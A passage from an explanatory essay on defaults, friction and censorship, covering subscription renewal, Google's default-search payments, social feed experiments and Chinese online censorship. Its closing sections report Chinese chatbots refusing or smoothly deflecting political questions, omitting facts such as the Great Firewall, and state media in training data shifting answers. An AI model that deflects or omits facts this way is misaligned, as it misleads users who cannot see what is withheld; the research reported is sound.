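Many readers evidently foresaw the problem. Some may have expected to forget to cancel, while others may not have wanted the bother of cancelling on time. Either way, the seller loses by using the default, and a newspaper that looked only at the first few months would miss most of that loss.

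A hypothetical example shows why sellers may use automatic renewal anyway. Suppose 100 people take a free trial that ends unless they subscribe, and 20 of them like the service enough to pay for ten months, giving the seller 200 monthly fees. With automatic renewal, only 70 people take the trial. If the same proportion like the service enough to stay for ten months, those 14 people pay 140 fees. The seller makes up the difference if the other 56 each forget to cancel for just over one month. It earns less with automatic renewal only if those 56 cancel sooner, or if the people who were put off would have become valuable customers later.

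Cautious readers protected themselves by avoiding the newspaper's offer, so the forgotten payments came from those who were less cautious or who misjudged themselves. Prime customers could lack even this protection, because someone who thinks that the orange button only speeds up a delivery does not know that there is a subscription to avoid. The FTC alleged that when an Amazon designer asked Lindsay about such sign-ups, he replied that even people who had joined unknowingly would see what a great programme Prime was and stay. The newspaper experiment gives little support to this argument, since many readers avoided a renewal that they could foresee.

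### The FTC's cancellation rule

ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel but does not define "simple". In October 2024 the FTC adopted a more specific "click-to-cancel" rule for nearly all subscriptions. Sellers would have had to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and offer it through the same medium, so they could not have required customers who joined online to phone a call centre. It would also have been very hard to defend a four-page cancellation process for a service that took two clicks to join.

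A federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, struck down the whole rule for procedural reasons on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. When a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives with its proposal. The FTC first estimated a smaller effect. An administrative judge found otherwise, but the agency still published only a final analysis. The court held that this had deprived businesses of the chance to challenge the analysis before the FTC decided. It did not rule that the FTC lacked the power to require easy cancellation.

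The FTC started again in early 2026 with an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any binding text. To make a new rule, it must then publish a proposal, consider objections and vote. If the costs are again high enough, the proposal must include the preliminary analysis. Meanwhile, companies remain subject to ROSCA and to automatic-renewal laws in states such as California.

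A similar new rule would help people who try to cancel, but the card-replacement evidence suggests that sellers earn a great deal from people who never try. The FTC originally proposed that the 2024 rule require yearly reminders for many subscriptions, which would have reached some of these people, but it dropped that requirement from the final version. Under Amazon's settlement, a new rule, if the FTC adopts one, will replace the order's terms on how the company sells and cancels Prime.

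## Default search engines and default news feeds

A default search engine influences which websites its users find. When someone types a question into a browser's address bar, the browser sends it to the search engine that the browser's maker chose, unless the user has picked another. Social media apps likewise open on a feed whose order the company has chosen.

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. It spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, according to court findings cited in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The California Lawyers Association lists Apple, Mozilla, Samsung, Motorola, Verizon and AT&T among Google's partners.

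### The US case against Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Mehta (2025) explains in *United States v. Google LLC* that Google's contracts for default positions had for more than a decade tied up the most efficient ways of reaching search users. Rivals that handle fewer searches have less data for improving their results and less advertising revenue to bid for default positions.

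In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to order a later sale of the Android operating system if other measures failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. But Google may still pay to be the default, because Mehta thought a ban on payments could harm partners such as Apple. The final judgment of 5 December 2025 runs for six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), and limits default contracts to one year at a time.

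The ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google Assistant and the app for Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* reports that Google can still pay for non-exclusive placement of Gemini, so it can pay phone makers to preinstall the app but can't require them to exclude other chatbots. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that threaten traditional search. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that he also said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if his other measures did not restore competition.

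Both sides appealed. Google argues that it won its position through "competition on the merits" and that such competition never breaks antitrust law (brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want the appeals court to ban payments for defaults on phones. Otherwise, they say, Google could buy future defaults with the profits of its past misconduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

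### Paying people to try Bing

Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away" and that people use its search engine because it is better. Allcott and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2024 with American desktop and laptop users. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 of them kept it for the full two months. About 96% had been using Google and the rest Microsoft's Bing.

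The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks. The active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then got step-by-step help setting it. A third group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for 14 days, and then also had to make an active choice. The last group could earn $10 by changing their default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterwards.

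The table gives Bing's share of searches in each group, including people who turned the money down:

| Group of Google users | While Bing use was paid | Near the end of the two months |
|---|---|---|
| Control | not paid | 1% |
| Active choice | not paid | 2.5% |
| Paid for 14 days, then asked to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Paid for 2 days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |

These groups let Allcott and colleagues separate three things that could keep people on Google. One is switching cost, the trouble of changing the setting. If many people wanted Bing but found the change too much trouble, a large share of the active-choice group should have switched to it, but only 1.2% did. The researchers estimate the switching cost at less than a cent per fortnight.

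Another possibility is that people underestimate Bing. Both the active-choice group and the 14-day group made an active choice, but only the 14-day group had first been paid to use Bing. Of those who had switched for the money, 33% chose to keep Bing. Their ratings of its quality relative to Google's also rose, closing about a third of the original gap. In an exit survey, 66% of those who had kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Whether they had discovered that it was good or had just got used to it, people came to value Bing more after using it.

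The third is inattention. People in the two-day group had no further prompt to think about their search engine, and many more of them were still using Bing at the end, partly because more people had accepted the shorter offer. But among those who took the money and met its conditions, Bing's final share was still higher in the two-day group, at 46% compared with 35% in the 14-day group. This comparison probably understates the effect of inattention, since the two-day offer would have attracted people too attached to Google to leave it for 14 days. When asked why they still used Bing, 42% of the two-day group said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it.

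Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the setting. This is consistent with the tiny effect of active choice. If a third of Google users never think about their search engine, and fewer than 3% of that third would pick Bing if they did, inattention keeps only about one Google user in a hundred from Bing. When Bing is the default, the inattentive third stay on Bing, though most of them would prefer Google.

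The payments also showed how strongly people preferred one search engine over another. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, so many people hardly mind which one they use, but $25 raised it only to 74%. The median Chrome user would want about $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after getting to know it. That 21-cent difference can move a large share of the market because so many people are close to indifferent.

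### Does Google's share depend on the default?

The researchers then used their estimates to simulate what would happen in the American desktop market under different rules. The gains in the table are averages per user per year, in dollars:

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain to users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Active choice in every browser | 89.1% | $5.47 |
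| Accurate beliefs about quality, defaults unchanged | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Accurate beliefs and active choice | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | $0.06 |

Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if everyone chose actively and knew how good both search engines were, so its share doesn't depend on the default alone. But a default can also affect what people would choose for themselves. Most Google users would choose Google today partly because they have never used anything else, and the default is one reason they haven't.

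This helps explain why Google pays so much for a position that hardly changes what its current users would choose. If it stopped paying, a browser maker could sell the default to Microsoft instead of showing customers a neutral list, and in the simulation Google's share would then fall by 39 percentage points. The payments seem much more reasonable as protection against a rival's default than as a way to keep users who want to leave.

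In these estimates, defaults serve users of Microsoft's Edge browser worst. Edge uses Bing by default, and active choice would be worth $41.73 a year to the average Edge user, compared with 8 cents to the average Chrome user. In the experiment, 14% of Bing users switched to Google when they had to choose. Only 65 participants used Bing, so these figures are rough, but they are a good reason not to assume that weakening defaults always hurts the largest firm.

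The loss of $72.93 from a universal Bing default is less certain. It comes mainly from people who strongly prefer Google but never notice that they could switch back. The experiment lasted only two months, and someone who dislikes Bing enough to refuse $25 would surely notice within a year or two. The experiment also covered only desktop and laptop computers, whereas many of Google's contracts concern phones, where changing the search engine may take more effort. The participants were paid survey takers, who may respond more to small payments than other people.

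### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and the United States

A choice screen makes users pick a search engine from a list. The European Commission's 2018 decision against Google led to one on Android devices in the EU. In a 2025 study of remedies in Europe and Russia, the economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that the EU screen had only a small effect on market shares. Omar Vásquez Duque's 2022 online survey experiment also found that making users choose changed little, and that mistaken beliefs about rivals contributed to Google's share.

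The Russian search engine Yandex gained substantial search share on Android in Russia after a 2017 settlement with Google introduced a choice screen. Russians already knew Yandex well, so they could switch from Google without trying an unfamiliar search engine. The settlement also stopped Google from demanding exclusive preinstallation, so the choice screen may not explain the whole gain.

People can't learn from a list of names what it is like to use a search engine they have never tried. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest delaying the choice screen until people have used Bing for two weeks. In their simulation, this reduces Google's share by almost 15 percentage points without making users worse off on average. It would be odd for a regulator to order this, since it means first giving most people a product they don't want. However, the compulsory choice after two weeks avoids the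 worst feature of an ordinary default, which is that inattentive people never leave it.

The American remedies give people little new reason to try a rival. Google can still pay to be the default, and sharing its data with Bing would hardly help if users don't notice the improvement. In a more speculative part of their analysis, Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8% and leave Google's market share almost unchanged. This supports the states' argument that the orders are too weak to reduce Google's share. But it doesn't show that banning payments for default status would benefit users, who could end up with a default they like less.

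### Ranked and chronological feeds

Feeds raise a similar question about whether a default reflects people's preferences or helps form them. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows. A feed ranked by predicted engagement starts with the posts the user is most likely to respond to. The platform's software estimates the chance that the user will like, reply to or share each available post, then combines these chances into a score that gives more weight to the responses the company values most.

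Suppose a platform counts a reply as ten times as valuable as a like. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insult to a politician and a 6% chance of replying, so the insult scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65. The insult appears first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

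A chronological feed has its own bias, since accounts that post constantly take up most of the space. But it follows a rule that users can understand, and it doesn't use predictions about them.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2020 that tested what happens when people leave the ranked feed. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some of them got a chronological feed and the others kept the default ranked feed. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds,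 and the academics had the final say over what they published.

The chronological feed cut people's time on the platform by about a fifth compared with the ranked feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

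The chronological feed also changed what users saw, though not always for the better. On Facebook, users saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

Guess and colleagues found that none of this significantly changed people's political knowledge or attitudes, including how far apart they were on the issues and their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

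Other experiments in the same project had similar results. When the researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, people saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment that greatly reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil language and to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but polarisation did not fall.

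These null results come from large samples, so they are fairly good evidence that switching established users to a chronological feed for three months has little effect on their politics. They can't measure what years of ranked feeds had already done, or how ranking affects what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that everyone else on the platform was still posting for a ranked feed, so a journalist or politician who had learned to attract attention with anger had no reason to stop.

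### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, offers both kinds of feed in separate tabs and uses the ranked one by default. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could therefore run an experiment without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the other, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

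The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
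| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. On all the policy and current-events questions combined, switching it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That shift is small but notable after seven weeks of a different setting. As in the Meta study, neither change affected affective polarisation, and people did not change which party they supported.

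Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to compare what the same person would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27% and 22%. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one.

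Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. The results also apply only to one platform at one time. X can change its algorithm at any time, and a feed that promoted liberal posts might have shifted opinions the other way.

### Why the effects are not mirror images

The X experiment found that switching to the ranked feed made people more conservative, but it found no effect from leaving that feed. It was precise enough to rule out a shift of the same size in the opposite direction, and more people were in the part that tested leaving the ranked feed than in the part that tested switching to it.

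Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is turned off. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranked feed shows this person posts by five activists, who each post 20 times a day, and the person follows them all. After switching back to the chronological feed, the person still follows the activists, who now write 100 of the 200 daily posts in it.

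After the experiment, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of participants who had used that setting before it began. Those who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had never left it. Only a small number of participants supplied this information, but the pattern is what one would expect if new follows made the effect last.

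Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have cared more about control or reacted differently to unfamiliar posts. The effect on them may therefore differ from the effect on a new user who keeps the default ranked feed.

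Bing's gains in the search experiment lasted because two weeks of using it changed what people thought of it. Similarly, seven weeks with a new feed changed whom people followed. These effects remained after people were free to leave the default, so an experiment that only removes a default, as the Meta study did, can miss them.

Some researchers have reduced polarisation more by changing how feeds are ranked than by removing the ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X. After a week, affective polarisation had changed by about as much as it does in three years in the United States. The experiment did not test how long the change lasted, but it suggests that the political effect of a ranked feed depends heavily on which posts the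 ranking promotes.

Effects on a whole platform may also differ from effects on individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make online debate less segregated, even though the X experiment found no change in individual users' polarisation. It also finds that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of the months studied, so the usual assumption that ranking always increases engagement may be too simple.

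### The EU's right to a feed without profiling

People who switch off a ranked feed may not change their politics much, so the case for letting them do so depends more on control over what they see than on protecting democracy from bad opinions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users this control. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use personal data to predict what someone will like (profiling). Article 27(3) requires the setting for choosing between versions to be directly and easily accessible. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely.

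These rules don't require a chronological feed, because a platform could rank posts by their popularity among all users without profiling anyone. They also don't require platforms to make the unprofiled option the default.

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed not based on profiling, but the apps put users back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in September 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the organisation also complained that the option was hard to find and that people who chose it lost useful functions.

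On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the law and had to keep a user's choice in place until the user changed it, and make the option easy to reach. The judge rejected the idea that users deliberately choose to return to profiling when they move to another part of the app. This reasoning is close to that of the Planet49 judgment on pre-ticked cookie boxes. The judge also found that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

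The reset adds friction that users must overcome repeatedly. If someone opens Instagram ten times a day and needs three seconds to change the feed each time, the changes would take about three hours a year. That person has already changed the default once, so their return to the ranked feed is not evidence of what they want. Users who don't notice the reset are worse off, because they may believe they are looking at the feed they chose. The reset fits the accounts of manipulation as hidden influence and as trickery much better than a default that stays where the company set it.

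Meta argued that any order should last only until the Dutch elections later that month, and that it needed at least six to twelve months to make the changes. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to do anything. The judge gave Meta two weeks, but an appeals court extended the deadline to 31 December, as Bits of Freedom (2025) and Fabbri recount. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election that had led the court to treat the case as urgent. About 4% of users did not get them until at least mid-March.

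Meta withdrew its objections to the finding of a violation one working day before the appeal hearing and contested only procedural points, such as the urgency of the case, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. The appeals court upheld the ruling on 10 March 2026 and, as Fabbri reports, doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act and would challenge the ruling in full proceedings. By May it had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts.

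The order applies only to users in the Netherlands. The European Commission is separately pursuing Meta over addictive design, but as of July 2026 it had not explained what Article 27(3) requires in practice. Meta says the matter belongs with European regulators, not national courts, but the Act can also be enforced through private lawsuits.

Fabbri asks whether people will use the control if they get it. On X, where the chronological feed was one tab away, about a quarter of participants were using it before the experiment. A lasting switch could serve a minority of that size well, but it won't help people who never look for it. Since the profiled feed remains the default, new users will usually have chosen many of the accounts they follow from its suggestions before they find the switch.

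## Censorship in China through friction and flooding

A government can keep people on approved news by much the same means that a platform can use to keep them on its default feed. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening people with punishment so that they censor themselves. The government uses it mainly on journalists, activists, academics and people with many followers online. Friction makes information take more time or money to get, without putting it out of reach. Flooding adds distracting material, so people must work harder to find what matters. Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, since anyone willing to spend the extra time or money can still get the information.

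Suppose someone in Nanjing hears about an explosion at a chemical plant. A foreign news site won't load, a search brings up only the official statement, and a friend's post about the smoke has disappeared. Nobody has forbidden this person to look further. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad, would open the foreign site, but it takes time to set up and often costs money. Meanwhile, Chinese sites offer plenty of other things to read. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, Roberts explained that most internet users are impatient, so small differences in convenience can greatly change what they read.

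Surveys cited in Roberts's testimony found that only 3–5% of urban residents used a VPN. Only half of urban internet users knew about the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Many of those who knew how to get round it but didn't said that they had no reason to or that it was too much trouble, and very few said they were afraid. People who blame a failed page on a bad connection don't know that anyone is influencing them, so this friction is hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense. Amazon's cancellation pages, by contrast, were visible to the customers who had to click through them.

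### Free access for students in Beijing

Low VPN use could mean that VPNs are too expensive or inconvenient, or that people have little interest in the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, distinguished between these explanations by removing most of the expense and inconvenience. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already had a way round the firewall. They randomly gave two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast circumvention tool, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

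Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. These students got newsletters about blocked news sites for two months. Over the next two months, they could take four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that was easy to find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Students who used the tool regularly spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but almost none of that time on blocked news sites, and this did not change over the 18 months.

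In the search model, almost everyone should look when doing so takes almost no money or effort, unless they expect to find almost nothing of value. The students seem to have expected this. Nearly all knew about the censorship, but those who had never used a tool to bypass it tended to think that foreign reports would add little to domestic ones. The newsletters alone made little difference, so being unaware of the sites was not the main obstacle either.

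The quizzes got students to read the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Counting those who never activated the tool, encouraged students read the newspaper for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than students with access alone. By comparison, its paying American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its website. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought one. Like the Google users whom researchers paid to try Bing, the students valued the alternative more after using it, although habit may also explain why they continued.

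Reading foreign news changed the students' views considerably. The encouraged students with access predicted Chinese economic growth of 5.9%, about 0.9 percentage points lower than the others did, and their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. Among the others, 21% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students with access. These students were no more likely than the others to report joining protests.

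The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey. Fear of the state doesn't explain much here, though it may matter more for other people. A $2.50 prize would hardly overcome a serious fear, and most participants used the tool to visit pornographic sites even though they knew it logged their browsing.

What the students learned spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship survived a large increase in free access, but not free access combined with encouragement for every student.

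### The sudden block of Instagram

Friction works less well against something people already want. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had millions of users in mainland China. Roberts and William Hobbs studied what happened next, using posts tagged with mainland locations.

The number of people posting to Instagram each day fell by almost half. The other 53% kept posting, which required evading the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Roberts believes the block led to millions of VPN downloads.

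A VPN bought to reach Instagram also opens every other blocked site. On the day Instagram was blocked, people in mainland China created new Twitter accounts at more than seven times the usual rate. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump in the same way, so interest in the protests is unlikely to explain the increase. Most of the new users were not looking for politics, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Within a couple of days, though, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also rose by about 160,000, although these counts include readers outside China.

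This can be reconciled with the Beijing experiment, where students with free access ignored the news. The 160,000 page views are few compared with the millions of new VPNs, so most of the new users may have behaved much like the students. The page views also came during a crisis, when uncensored news is more valuable. When the government blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, the students who noticed spent significantly more time reading it.

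The block put one more site out of reach for people without a VPN, but it made political information easier to reach for those who got one. Getting the VPN was most of the effort of evading censorship, and looking up a banned topic afterwards took only a few more seconds. A government that relies on friction therefore has reason to avoid suddenly blocking things people use every day.

### Government workers posing as the public

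Flooding is harder to study because the people who do it pretend to be someone else. In 2014 an anonymous blogger leaked two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) draws on 43,757 social media posts from these emails, which workers had reported to the office as completed assignments. Nearly all the posts came from government offices. King and colleagues found no evidence that the writers were paid by the post, although such writers are popularly called the "50-cent party" after their rumoured fee per post.

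Most journalists and scholars had believed that these writers argued with the government's critics. King and colleagues compared the leaked posts with posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party. They also looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties, using patterns they had found in the leak:

| Content | Accused users | Leaked posts | Similar accounts elsewhere |
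|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to heroes | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| Praise or suggestions that avoid argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reports | 8% | very few | 18% |
| Argument for or against a position | 36% | almost none | 4% |
| Taunting of foreign countries | 29% | almost none | 4% |

To check whether the accounts outside Zhanggong belonged to government writers, the researchers privately and tactfully asked their owners whether they had experience in "public opinion guidance". Of those who answered, 59% said they did, compared with 57% of the known government writers from Zhanggong and 19% of ordinary users.

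The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Qingming festival, when people visit graves and sometimes commemorate those killed at Tiananmen. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported within hours that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the posts are meant to change the subject when people might otherwise organise.

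They estimate that the government writes about 448 million such posts a year, a rough figure scaled up from the leak to the district, the province and the country. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users would give about 328 million. The published total is higher because the calculation uses two different counts of internet users in the province. They also estimate that the government writes one in every 178 posts on commercial sites, but their own figures of 212 million government posts among 80 billion give about one in 380.

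### Dilution or choice overload?

In the search model, flooding lowers q, the share of options that are relevant to the person searching. With one government post in every 380, q barely falls. Suppose one post in twenty would tell a reader something important, and the reader looks at twenty posts a day. The reader then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one important post that day, and spreading the government's posts evenly over the year would reduce that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

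A burst of posts in one place can have a much larger effect. If a local forum has 200 posts in an evening, ten of them about a riot, and officials add 800 cheerful posts, the share about the riot, q, falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that someone reading twenty posts learns about the riot falls from 64% to 18%. People also become less willing to look. If the effort of glancing at a post is 0.001 on the model's scale, the threshold d* falls from 0.80 to 0.55, so a reader whose alternative is a television drama worth 0.6 now watches the drama instead of reading the forum.

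Missing the news because of extra posts fits the broad definition of choice overload, since adding options led to a worse outcome. But the problem differs from the one in the jam experiment, where shoppers may struggle to decide between 24 jams. A reader scrolling through slogans has nothing difficult to compare and may not feel overloaded. Dilution is also easier to overcome, because the reader could avoid the 800 posts by searching for the name of the town, unless the censor had removed the results. Friction in the search engine therefore makes flooding more effective.

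It is unknown how well flooding works in practice. King and colleagues could measure what the government posted, but not how much it distracted people. They have stronger evidence that flooding is manipulative. When people post on official assignment but present the posts as their own enthusiasm as citizens, they mislead readers about who is speaking. This fits the trickery account of manipulation even if every slogan is sincere.

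### AI-written posts and state media in training data

People wrote the leaked posts by hand, and King and colleagues found no sign of bots. To make up a tenth of all posts on commercial sites, government workers would have had to write about 9 billion a year, more than forty times the estimate. AI makes that volume practical, so it is reasonable to forecast much heavier flooding, though people may not read the extra posts.

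In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users had generated comments in bulk for TikTok, X and other foreign platforms. They often generated both a post and its replies. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, said that using AI had not generally brought them more engagement. A company can report only on the campaigns it catches, and crude ones are easier to catch. Even so, AI-generated comments can distract people only if people see them.

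State media can also influence people who never read it, because AI companies train chatbots on text from the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other sites before it reached the dataset.

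To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model, on different Chinese documents. Training on 6,400 state-scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Commercial chatbots also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, but outsiders can't vary those models' training data to prove the cause.

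Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintended, but warn that governments now have more reason to seek it. It would avoid the main weakness of flooding, because a state that changes a chatbot's answer doesn't need thousands of posts to catch the attention of the person asking.

### Chatbots that refuse, omit or deflect

Chinese law also regulates chatbots directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time (DeepSeek about 36%), while the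 five American models refused less than 3% of the time.

Some answers were misleading in ways a user might not notice. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, answered that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the Great Firewall. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese nuclear scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models, but two of the Chinese models did about as well as the American ones.

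The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu did not measure the effect of the rules. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the rules took effect, but one model is weak evidence.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers a refusal by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse to help with a political activity set in China than with the same activity set abroad or in an invented country. Whether a request would help people organise mattered more than whether it criticised the government, and the models often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. Human censors in China have similarly tolerated much criticism while removing posts that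 could bring crowds together. The models were less selective, and also refused some criticism that posed little risk of collective action.

In Chinese, the models more often deflected a request instead of refusing it outright. This could make the restriction harder to notice. Users can see from a refusal that something is being withheld, and Roberts's work suggests that visible censorship sometimes leads people to look for what is missing. They get no such sign from a smooth answer on a related subject. Liu and colleagues did not test how users respond, so this remains a prediction. They found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get round by rewording a request. For users who know that an answer is missing and are willing to keep trying, a chatbot's refusal can be another form of friction.

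## Chatbots that steer shoppers to sponsored products

A chatbot can leave a product out of an answer about shopping, just as it can leave a fact out of an answer about politics. A traveller who doesn't want to read thirty insurance policies can ask a chatbot, which might recommend three. This relieves much of the choice overload, but it also lets whoever runs the chatbot control the traveller's consideration set (the options a person examines out of all those available).

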